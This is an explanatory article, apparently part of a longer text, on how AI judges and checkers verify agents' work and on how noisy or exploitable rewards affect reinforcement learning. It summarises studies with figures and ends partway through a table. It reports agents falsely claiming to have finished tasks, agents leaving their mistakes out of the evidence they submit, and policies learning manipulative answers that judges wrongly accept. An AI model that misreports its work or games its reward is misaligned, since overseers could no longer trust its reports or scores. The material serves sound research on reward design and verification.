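An AI judge can recognise a correct result that a fixed rule would reject, but it can also be too generous. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, measured both tendencies on 1,302 attempts by four models at 351 web tasks. Six experts studied the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and could open the environment when these weren't enough. For each attempt, they recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that might have side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating itself. A second expert labelled a subset of the attempts, and the two experts agreed about success on 89.3% of them.

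The researchers then compared 12 AI judges, and the benchmarks' own rules, against these labels. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, shown the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
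| Qwen2.5-VL, shown the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge that reads summaries of each change | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No AI judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each one accepted had failed. The rules had better precision but missed 44% of the successful attempts. For example, one rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

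These errors could change which agent looked better. On the WebArena benchmark, experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded at 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent at 33.3%. The rules put these rates at 25.6% and 29.5%, and the GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. Both methods reversed the experts' ranking, the rules by undercounting successes and the judge by overcounting them.

Judges did much worse at detecting side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time, whichever view of the final page it was given. This weakness is serious for agents that can spend money or delete files, because an attempt can meet its goal and still do harm.

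The models in this study are now old, and later judges have done better, though on other tasks. But even a judge with high accuracy can give a poor reward signal when most attempts fail.

### When most attempts fail

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and 10% succeed. The judge accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, so it is right 90% of the time. It accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so half of what it accepts is failure. In general, if a share $p$ of attempts succeed and the judge accepts a share $t$ of successes and $f$ of failures,

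$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}.$$

| Attempts that succeed | Precision if the judge accepts 10% of failures | Precision if it accepts 2% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 31% |
| 10% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 80% | 97% | 99% |

When successes are rare, reducing false positives improves precision far more than catching the last few successes. In the 10% row, raising $t$ from 90% to 100% only improves precision from 50% to 53%. The table is another reason for developers to choose tasks of medium difficulty.

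The problem is most direct when a developer trains the model to imitate the accepted attempts, because half of those examples would show failure. In reinforcement learning, a success still receives a higher reward than a failure on average. How much random error training can tolerate is a separate question.

Accuracy can hide a judge's poor performance when the agent rarely succeeds. In *ProRe*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on a phone-operating agent that succeeded in only 7.9% of its attempts. One judge was right 93.9% of the time, but it would have been right 92.1% of the time by rejecting every attempt. Its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 22%.

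Asking the judge several times can reduce false positives. If the pipeline collects three independent verdicts from the judge in the first example and requires at least two acceptances, it accepts 97% of successes and 3% of failures, and precision rises from 50% to 79%. But repeated verdicts from one model share many errors, so the real gain will be smaller, and the judge may need better evidence.

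### Evidence instead of the agent's word

An agent can write "Your ticket is booked" when the payment has not gone through, and a judge that accepts this sentence as proof will reward it anyway. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and judged the attempt successful. In another, a user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge credited it with a purchase.

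*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) compared how well a judge detects faults when it sees only an agent's final response and when it sees the full log of the agent's actions. The test used 637 pairs of attempts, each consisting of a clean version and one with a planted fault. With only the final response, the judge flagged clean versions more often (68%) than faulty ones (51%). With the full log, it flagged 13% of the clean versions and 84% of the faulty ones.

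A second agent can collect better evidence. In ProRe, a general-purpose model turns the original task into a checking task, and the second agent carries it out in the same app after the first has finished. For the train booking, the second agent would open the list of bookings and the calendar. The model then compares what the two agents found. Checking a task is usually easier than doing it. On one set of phone tasks, the same agent completed 65.9% of the checking tasks but only 27.5% of the original ones.

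Averaged over three agents, ProRe's verdicts were right 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record. The gain was about 5 percentage points on one benchmark but only 1.5 and 3.0 on two others. ProRe cost about $0.06 per task. The second agent has to be competent, because with a small model in this role accuracy fell to 85.7%, below the 88.8% the system reached without any checking. If the second agent clicks carelessly, it could also alter the state it is supposed to inspect.

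Dai and colleagues used these verdicts to decide when an agent should try again. One agent's success rate rose from 56.5% to 67.2%, but the gain was only about 4 points smaller with other judges. They left reinforcement learning for future work.

Another approach is to have the agent prove its own success. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) had agents finish each phone task by submitting the numbers of a few steps in their record. The software then showed the judge those actions and the environment's responses exactly as they had occurred, so the agent could choose the evidence but not alter it. The agent could also take extra steps to create evidence, such as opening the list of transactions after adding an expense. The judge had to assume that anything the evidence didn't show hadn't happened.

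The agents gained up to 26 points over the same models without training. Part of this gain came from first imitating stronger models. Reinforcement learning then added 0.3 to 9.4 points, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 10.1% to 26.8% after imitation and to 36.2% after reinforcement learning. An AI judge also produced these final scores, and the experiments covered a single benchmark. Cai and colleagues noticed that the agents were overfitting to the 726 training tasks. The main results don't include training with a judge that reads the whole record, so they don't show how much the chosen evidence itself contributed.

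An agent that chooses the evidence of its own work can leave out its mistakes. A screenshot of the right train ticket proves that the agent bought it, but not that it bought only one. If the agent bought a second ticket, it has no reason to submit the screen that shows that purchase.

In the third approach, the judge searches the full record itself. Sanayei and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, built SAURON, which does this for tasks with a written rubric. In their running example, a user asks for an updated spending report, and the agent replies that it has finished. An investigating model finds Amazon spending of $1,147 in the saved report, but finds $1,832.48 in the account data recorded in the agent's log. It submits each finding as a claim with a pointer to its source. A program compares simple values, and a separate model checks claims that need interpretation,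 seeing only the claim and the passage it cites. The system marks a criterion as met only if verified claims support it.

On 2,586 criteria that people had labelled, SAURON reached an F1 of 0.96 at spotting unmet criteria. The next-best method, which inspected the final state but not the log, reached 0.92 and cost more. A judge that read only the agent's response reached 0.65. In the planted-fault test, SAURON flagged 97% of the faulty attempts and 2% of the clean ones. It did especially well when an action had silently failed to change anything. In those cases, two other methods with the full log flagged clean attempts more often than faulty ones, because the log alone looked fine.

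Access to the log accounted for most of the improvement, since removing it lowered F1 by 0.15. Checking the claims raised F1 by only 0.03 but accounted for 40% of the cost. The whole system cost about $3 per attempt, so judging eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $24,000. On a benchmark of real agent errors, where the judge often has to search the entire log, the system found more errors than competing methods but cost two to three times as much.

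These results come from the system's developers, and the labelled attempts all came from one agent in one simulated setting. Sanayei and colleagues haven't yet used SAURON as a training reward. If its error rates on planted faults carried over to an agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts, 22% of the attempts SAURON accepted would be failures.

### What a shortened record leaves out

Long records are expensive to read, so a pipeline may shorten them before judging. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took cases that judges had decided correctly with the full record and repeated the judgments with some of the evidence hidden. They used seven models and four ways of judging.

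| What the judge no longer saw | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Individual operations, merged into one larger action | 31.0% |
| Work that the agent had passed to another agent, except the result | 30.9% |
| Earlier history, replaced by a marker | 20.3% |

The last row doesn't measure the effect of a written summary, which might preserve more of the evidence or introduce mistakes. NNetNav's poor precision in AgentRewardBench is a reason to be cautious about summaries, but NNetNav also used a different model and scoring scale from the other judges.

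When operations were merged, judges that answered directly gave wrong verdicts in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to identify their evidence gave wrong verdicts in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. The second result may be better for training despite the missing verdicts, because when a judge gives no verdict, a developer can retrieve the missing part of the log or leave the attempt out. However, leaving out many such attempts would bias training towards work that is easy to judge.

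Restoring the hidden evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Missing evidence didn't cause all of the loss, however, since in a smaller test, asking the judge again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33%. Restoring only the names of the actions recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. Sheshanarayana and Goli suggest keeping the original evidence so that a judge can retrieve it. SAURON's searches work this way, and giving it the full log at once improved F1 by only 0.01 while tripling the cost.

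### What people label, and how the rewards combine

People can't read every attempt an agent makes in training. Reading the 1.2 million attempts from the first stage of Nemotron 3 Super's training would take 100,000 hours at five minutes each. Human labels are more useful for testing AI judges, as in AgentRewardBench, and for auditing programmatic checks, as OpenAI has done.

Dai and colleagues describe a task that involved taking two photos, in which even a person couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the agent had succeeded, so labellers may also need access to the final state. Clear criteria matter too. SAURON's judgments differed from the human labels on 65 criteria, and in 48 of these cases it applied a stricter reading of the criterion than the labellers did. Only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed.

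Nemotron 3 Super moves from programmatic rewards to human feedback in stages. Within a stage, each task can have its own check and its own scoring scale, because GRPO compares only attempts at the same task. The relative sizes of signals matter much more when several are combined into one task's reward.

The reward for the tool-using agent in Nemotron 3.5 Super shows this: the share $c$ of required criteria met, or $0.25c - 0.25$ after an unrequested side effect. Suppose the train booking has four criteria, one of which is the calendar entry:

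| Attempt | Criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Calendar entry missing | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Everything right, but the agent also bought a railcard | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Railcard bought and calendar entry missing | 3 of 4 | −0.06 |

The agent loses more reward for the railcard than for the missing calendar entry, which is probably what the user would want. But the penalty works only if the pipeline detects the railcard. The judge in AgentRewardBench was bad at detecting side effects, so a program that compares the account before and after the attempt would be safer.

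Small bonuses can have large effects. SmartSnap gave 0.2 for submitting relevant evidence, even if the task failed, and another 0.8 for success. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but three include relevant evidence and earn 0.2 while the others earn 0. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the three get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, the same as if three attempts had succeeded and the rest had earned 0. When no attempt succeeds, training therefore reinforces submitting relevant evidence as strongly as it would otherwise reinforce completing the task. Without the division, the advantages would be only +0.125 and −0.075.

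## How much random error can reinforcement learning tolerate?

Suppose the server that runs the tests for the bug-fixing agent sometimes crashes, and the pipeline records each crash as a failed repair. Good repairs of every kind lose their reward equally often, so the agent can't do anything to avoid the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the work is right, not on the task or any other feature of the output. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, so they are less dangerous than errors it can learn to trigger. They still weaken the reward, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

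### Two error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by two numbers. FP is the probability that it accepts wrong work, and FN is the probability that it rejects right work. If the true reward $r$ is 1 for right work and 0 for wrong work, the observed reward $\tilde r$ averages $1-\mathrm{FN}$ in the first case and $\mathrm{FP}$ in the second. One formula covers both:

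$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r]=\mathrm{FP}+(1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN})\,r.$$

With a false positive rate (FP) of 0.05 and a false negative rate (FN) of 0.20, correct work receives an average reward of 0.80 and incorrect work receives 0.05. The errors shrink the gap between them from 1 to 0.75, a factor of $1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$.

According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the outcome of training depends on the sign of this factor. If it is positive, the policy still learns, but more slowly. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

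But a slower policy may not catch up. As with flipped preference labels, a smaller reward gap gives the KL penalty more weight, so the policy settles closer to the reference model however long it trains. Training budgets are also limited. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports code-generation results from *Rate or Fate?* with the factor at 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

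### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows both rates, the formula can be turned round. Subtracting FP from the observed reward and dividing by the factor gives

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\mathrm{FP}}{1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}},$$

whose average is exactly $r$. With the rates above, accepted work scores 0.95 / 0.75 = 1.27 and rejected work scores −0.05 / 0.75 = −0.07. Right work is accepted 80% of the time, so it averages 0.80 × 1.27 − 0.20 × 0.07 = 1, and wrong work averages 0.

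The correction makes individual rewards more erratic. If both error rates are 0.40, accepted work scores 3 and rejected work scores −2, so a single mistaken verdict moves the reward by 5 points. Cai and colleagues found that overestimating the error rates, which makes the divisor too small, also reduced performance.

Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction because it normalises rewards within each group, so 1.27 and −0.07 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. The researchers therefore use the corrected values directly in the update instead of the advantages.

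The second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate (FN) and avoids the division. It gives accepted answers a weight of FN and rejected answers a weight of FN − 1. With FN at 0.20, these weights are +0.20 and −0.80. Right answers are accepted 80% of the time, so their average weight is 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0. Wrong answers are accepted 5% of the time, so theirs is 0.05 × 0.20 − 0.95 × 0.80 = −0.75. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for right ones.

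Both weights equal the observed reward minus 0.80, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of an update. In this noise model, the uncorrected rewards already push the policy in the right direction, but more weakly. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Some of its benefit may come from bypassing GRPO's normalisation.

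To estimate false negatives during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. The small model rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and overturns 5, which suggests that about 50 of the 600 rejections were wrong. If the 400 acceptances are right, the false-negative rate is about 50 / 450 = 11%. The pipeline smooths this estimate over recent steps because the policy keeps changing.

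The researchers tested the method on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | AI judge | Checker with second opinions | Second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
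| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using the second opinions only to overturn rejections helped only one of the four models, perhaps because the small model also accepts some wrong answers.

With artificial noise (an FP of 0.10 and an FN of 0.20), both corrections nearly matched clean training. In a harder test, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Training without a correction lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. The factor was positive for every format, so a theory based on the two rates alone would have predicted slow progress instead of a decline.

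### Flipped rewards in code generation

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise training can tolerate without any correction. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, rewarding each attempt with the share of three unit tests it passed. Each time a problem came up in the main experiment, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse all the test results for all 16 attempts. They then scored the model on 90 other problems without reversing any results.

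Clean training reached an average score of 0.890 over two late evaluations. At the tested noise rates from 5% to 20%, noisy runs scored within one percentage point of this. The gap was 1.4 points at 25% noise and 2.0 points at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at higher noise rates, with the best score 8 points below the clean one at 40% and 30 points below at 50%.

The confidence intervals are wider than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. It covers only variation between training runs, not the choice of 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues warn that their results don't establish a general tolerance threshold. A smaller check on graduate-level science questions gave scores of 0.600 for clean training, 0.604 at 5% noise and 0.603 at 30%, each from a single run.

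Reversing a whole group is also an unusually mild kind of error. Take the earlier group of eight attempts with two passes, whose advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Reversing every reward turns these into −1.73 and +0.58. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one, so it still points the right way. Errors that strike attempts separately did more damage at the same 10% rate:

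| What each error reverses | Best score, Qwen3 8B | Best score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All test results for all attempts at a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's result for all attempts at a problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All test results for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result for one attempt | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of these figures come from one or two runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but both models show the same difference between shared and separate errors.

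Hard tasks may be one reason for this. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of eight failed attempts gives the policy no training signal, even if all eight verdicts are reversed. But if each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight failures is marked as a pass. If only one is, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest in the opening section's table, even though it is no better than the others. These errors fall on random attempts and their effects tend to cancel out over time, but they add noise to every update.

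Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. The smaller judge's errors were probably not random, so its result is weak evidence about tolerance for random noise.

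### Wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key stays the same every time the policy trains on the task. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that such errors do lasting damage. They rechecked a dataset from earlier research whose answer key was meant to contain only wrong answers, all produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. They found that 16.4% of these answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the original check had missed that an answer was equivalent to the correct one.

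They removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with training on correct answers on MATH-500, a standard test of competition mathematics, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other competition problems. Rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in the required format worked at least as well as training on the wrong answers. The loss in accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong. Training with random numbers as the answer key left the policy worse than before training.

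The model's own mistakes were easy to reinforce because it already tended to make them. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one. After training, the model was also less likely than before to solve a problem at least once in several attempts, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

Zhu and Kang found similar damage from errors that people had made. They checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the original tasks gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The forward correction from Cai and colleagues didn't reliably help with either the database tasks or the mathematics problems, even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rate for the mathematics problems. The correction assumes that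 errors affect right answers at random, but a wrong answer key rejects the right answer every time and rewards one particular wrong answer.

Some wrong answer keys do less harm because the policy never gives the answer they reward. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these keys inactive. Every attempt is marked wrong, so the task is wasted. Losing tasks this way can still hurt performance. With only 800 training tasks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 on six mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the keys were inactive and 36.1 when half were.

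Yang and colleagues also measured the policy's accuracy on the mislabelled tasks against the true answers. With half of the labels wrong, this accuracy first rose along with accuracy on the correctly labelled tasks, because skills learned on one task help with others, but the two later diverged. The researchers used the early period to correct the answer key. They replaced a task's answer when the policy's most common answer was becoming more frequent and stayed the same from one update to the next. With half of the keys inactive, this raised the average from 36.1 to 44.9.

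### Random rewards that seemed to help

A random reward accepts right and wrong work equally often, so the factor $1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$ is zero and the policy should learn nothing. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test, and Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

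Shao and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm had amplified habits from pretraining. They argued that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update, favours behaviour that is already likely. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It found the effect of clipping too small to provide a learning signal, reported gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributed them to the strength of the starting model.

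Another possible explanation for the gains from spurious rewards is that the model's training data included the test problems. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The same research found that the standard chat format had sharply lowered the Qwen model's starting score, so much of the apparent progress was recovery from that drop. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

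Contamination can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one after a little further training on higher-quality, task-focused data. When both learned from the same answers, written by the later version and given the same random rewards, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The difference must come from what each model already knew.

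Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In another comparison, which used answers from the earlier version, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Reporting only the best of a few runs would give a very misleading picture of what random rewards can do.

### Why the results differ

The effect of a 20% error rate depends on whether the errors change each time the policy sees a task or stay with the same tasks. If the pipeline redraws the errors each time, a task that the policy sees ten times gets about eight rounds of correct feedback and two of reversed feedback, and the correct rounds outweigh the reversed ones. If the errors are fixed to particular tasks, two tasks in ten give wrong feedback every time. This is the main reason Plesner and colleagues find small losses while Zhu and Kang find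 large ones.

The effect of a faulty task also depends on which answers it rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Reversed rewards favour every wrong answer to a question, and the model's wrong answers usually vary between attempts, whereas a faulty answer key built from the model's own mistakes keeps rewarding the same wrong answer.

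Tolerance for random error also varies between models. In Lv's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. In another study in the survey, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, although the training set-up may explain part of this. The researchers used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

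A short training run makes random errors look more harmful than they are, and fixed errors less harmful. Random errors mainly delay learning. Egashira and colleagues found that they slowed training on arithmetic problems without much effect on the final result. With fixed errors, accuracy on mislabelled tasks rises at first and falls behind only later.

The evidence is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most concern mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found none that trains an agent on long tasks with faulty verification. An agent's rewards probably contain both random and systematic errors. A crashed test server affects different attempts each time, while a test that accepts an incomplete repair will accept it every time. Repeating a check can therefore reveal random errors but not systematic ones.

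## When does training exploit errors in the reward?

A test that always accepts the same incomplete repair does little harm while the agent rarely writes that repair, but training can make the repair common. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a trick that the reward model wrongly scores above every honest answer. A developer who samples 16 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick an answer with the trick 15% of the time. With 100 samples this rises to 63%, and with 1,000 it happens almost always. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because each update makes high-scoring outputs more common in the next batch of attempts.

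### Rising scores, falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality with human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against one of them, and scored the results with the gold model.

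At first both scores rose. Then the small model's score kept rising while the gold score, which here counts as the true reward, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of the policy's drift $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For picking the best of $n$ samples and for reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

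A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means that the reward model's errors pull the curve down sooner. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for reinforcement learning at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the whole gain has gone at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the curve looks like this:

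| Drift $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

A developer who sees only the reward model's score cannot tell that the peak has passed. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then found that it also fit new data up to $n$ = 60,000.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing outputs that score one point higher then raises the true reward by half a point on average, so noise slows progress but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward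 model keeps favouring length even when extra length no longer helps.

Larger reward models and more labels both improved the true reward. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on the same labels four times brought no gain, while using four times as many labels helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same drift.

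Gao and colleagues found that a policy trained with a KL penalty had no higher true reward than one trained without it that had drifted equally far from the initial policy. The penalty worked like stopping training early, which helps only if the developer knows roughly where true reward peaks. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In theory, fresh labels work better. If a developer trains a new reward model for each of $k$ equal stretches of drift, the formula adds $\beta d\log k$ to the true reward. At the drift where a single reward model would peak, using two would raise the true reward by ln 2, or 69%. This assumes that each new reward model works as well around the current policy as the first did around the original one. Hahm and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on that assumption, because the irrelevant word kept spreading quickly through three rounds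 of fresh labels.

### What later work added

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that the same formula described DPO and related methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop the decline in the true reward.

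Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the number of labels affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward, assuming that rewards follow a normal distribution:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, raising $K$ brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Adding comparisons also has steeply diminishing returns. With $p=1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%.

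Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and using it to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model trained on those labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. However, the researchers only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, and left policy training to future work.

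### Errors among the best-scored outputs

Errors in the reward affect the policy most when they change which outputs score highest. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original policy's outputs have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta=0.1$. The top-scoring tenth then grows from 10% to 63% of what the policy writes, while the bottom half shrinks from 50% to 0.7%, so ranking two poor outputs in the wrong order changes almost nothing.

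Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument formally in *Chasing the Tail*. In their calculations, a reward that ranks only the best 10% of outputs correctly soon performs almost as well as a perfect reward. A reward that misranks the best outputs can look acceptable at low drift but fail as drift grows, much as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Accuracy averaged over all pairs can hide these errors, which may be one reason reward-model benchmarks predict training results so unevenly.

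Excellent answers are rare among a policy's own samples, so the researchers took them from stronger models. Training an ordinary reward model on such answers risks teaching it to reward their style, so they used the answers to improve rubrics instead. GPT-4.1 compared two answers that scored highly under the current rubric and added a criterion that separated them. In one medical case, the new criterion required the answer to say the patient needed urgent imaging.

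They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each version of the rubrics. On health questions, its win rate against a stronger model of the same size was 21.7% with the original rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined several times using strong, varied answers. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

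One reason may be that the refined rubrics were still poor at telling strong answers apart. With ties counted as errors, they scored the better of two strong answers higher 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won, but its preferences don't account for the whole gain, because the policy's score on HealthBench, whose rubrics doctors wrote, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

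### Which loophole comes first

A policy can't exploit an error it never encounters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine this with the judge's weakness in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times\mathrm{FPR}.$$

$N$ is the number of attempts in each training step, $p$ the share of the starting policy's attempts that use a certain trick, and FPR the judge's false-positive rate on that trick. The result is the expected number of wrongly rewarded attempts per step. Here is an invented example with 256 attempts per step:

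| Trick | Share of attempts | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 95% | 1.2 |
| C | 6% | 5% | 0.8 |

Exposure predicts that training will exploit A first. A developer who tests only the judge would instead worry most about B, and one who only counts the policy's outputs would worry about C.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. AI judges compared its answers with the correct ones, and their verdicts were the only reward. The researchers studied 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answers that such judges are known to accept. The policy almost never produced these by itself (19 of 174,760 responses), so the researchers added them to a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers rotated these shares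 between runs so that every kind appeared at every share, regardless of how often the judges wrongly accepted it.

The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Four judges each had six runs, three on easy problems and three on hard ones. The other three judges each had three runs on hard problems, and the remaining three runs were controls with no planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test outputs that were wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

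| Prediction from before training | Correct about the first exploited pattern |
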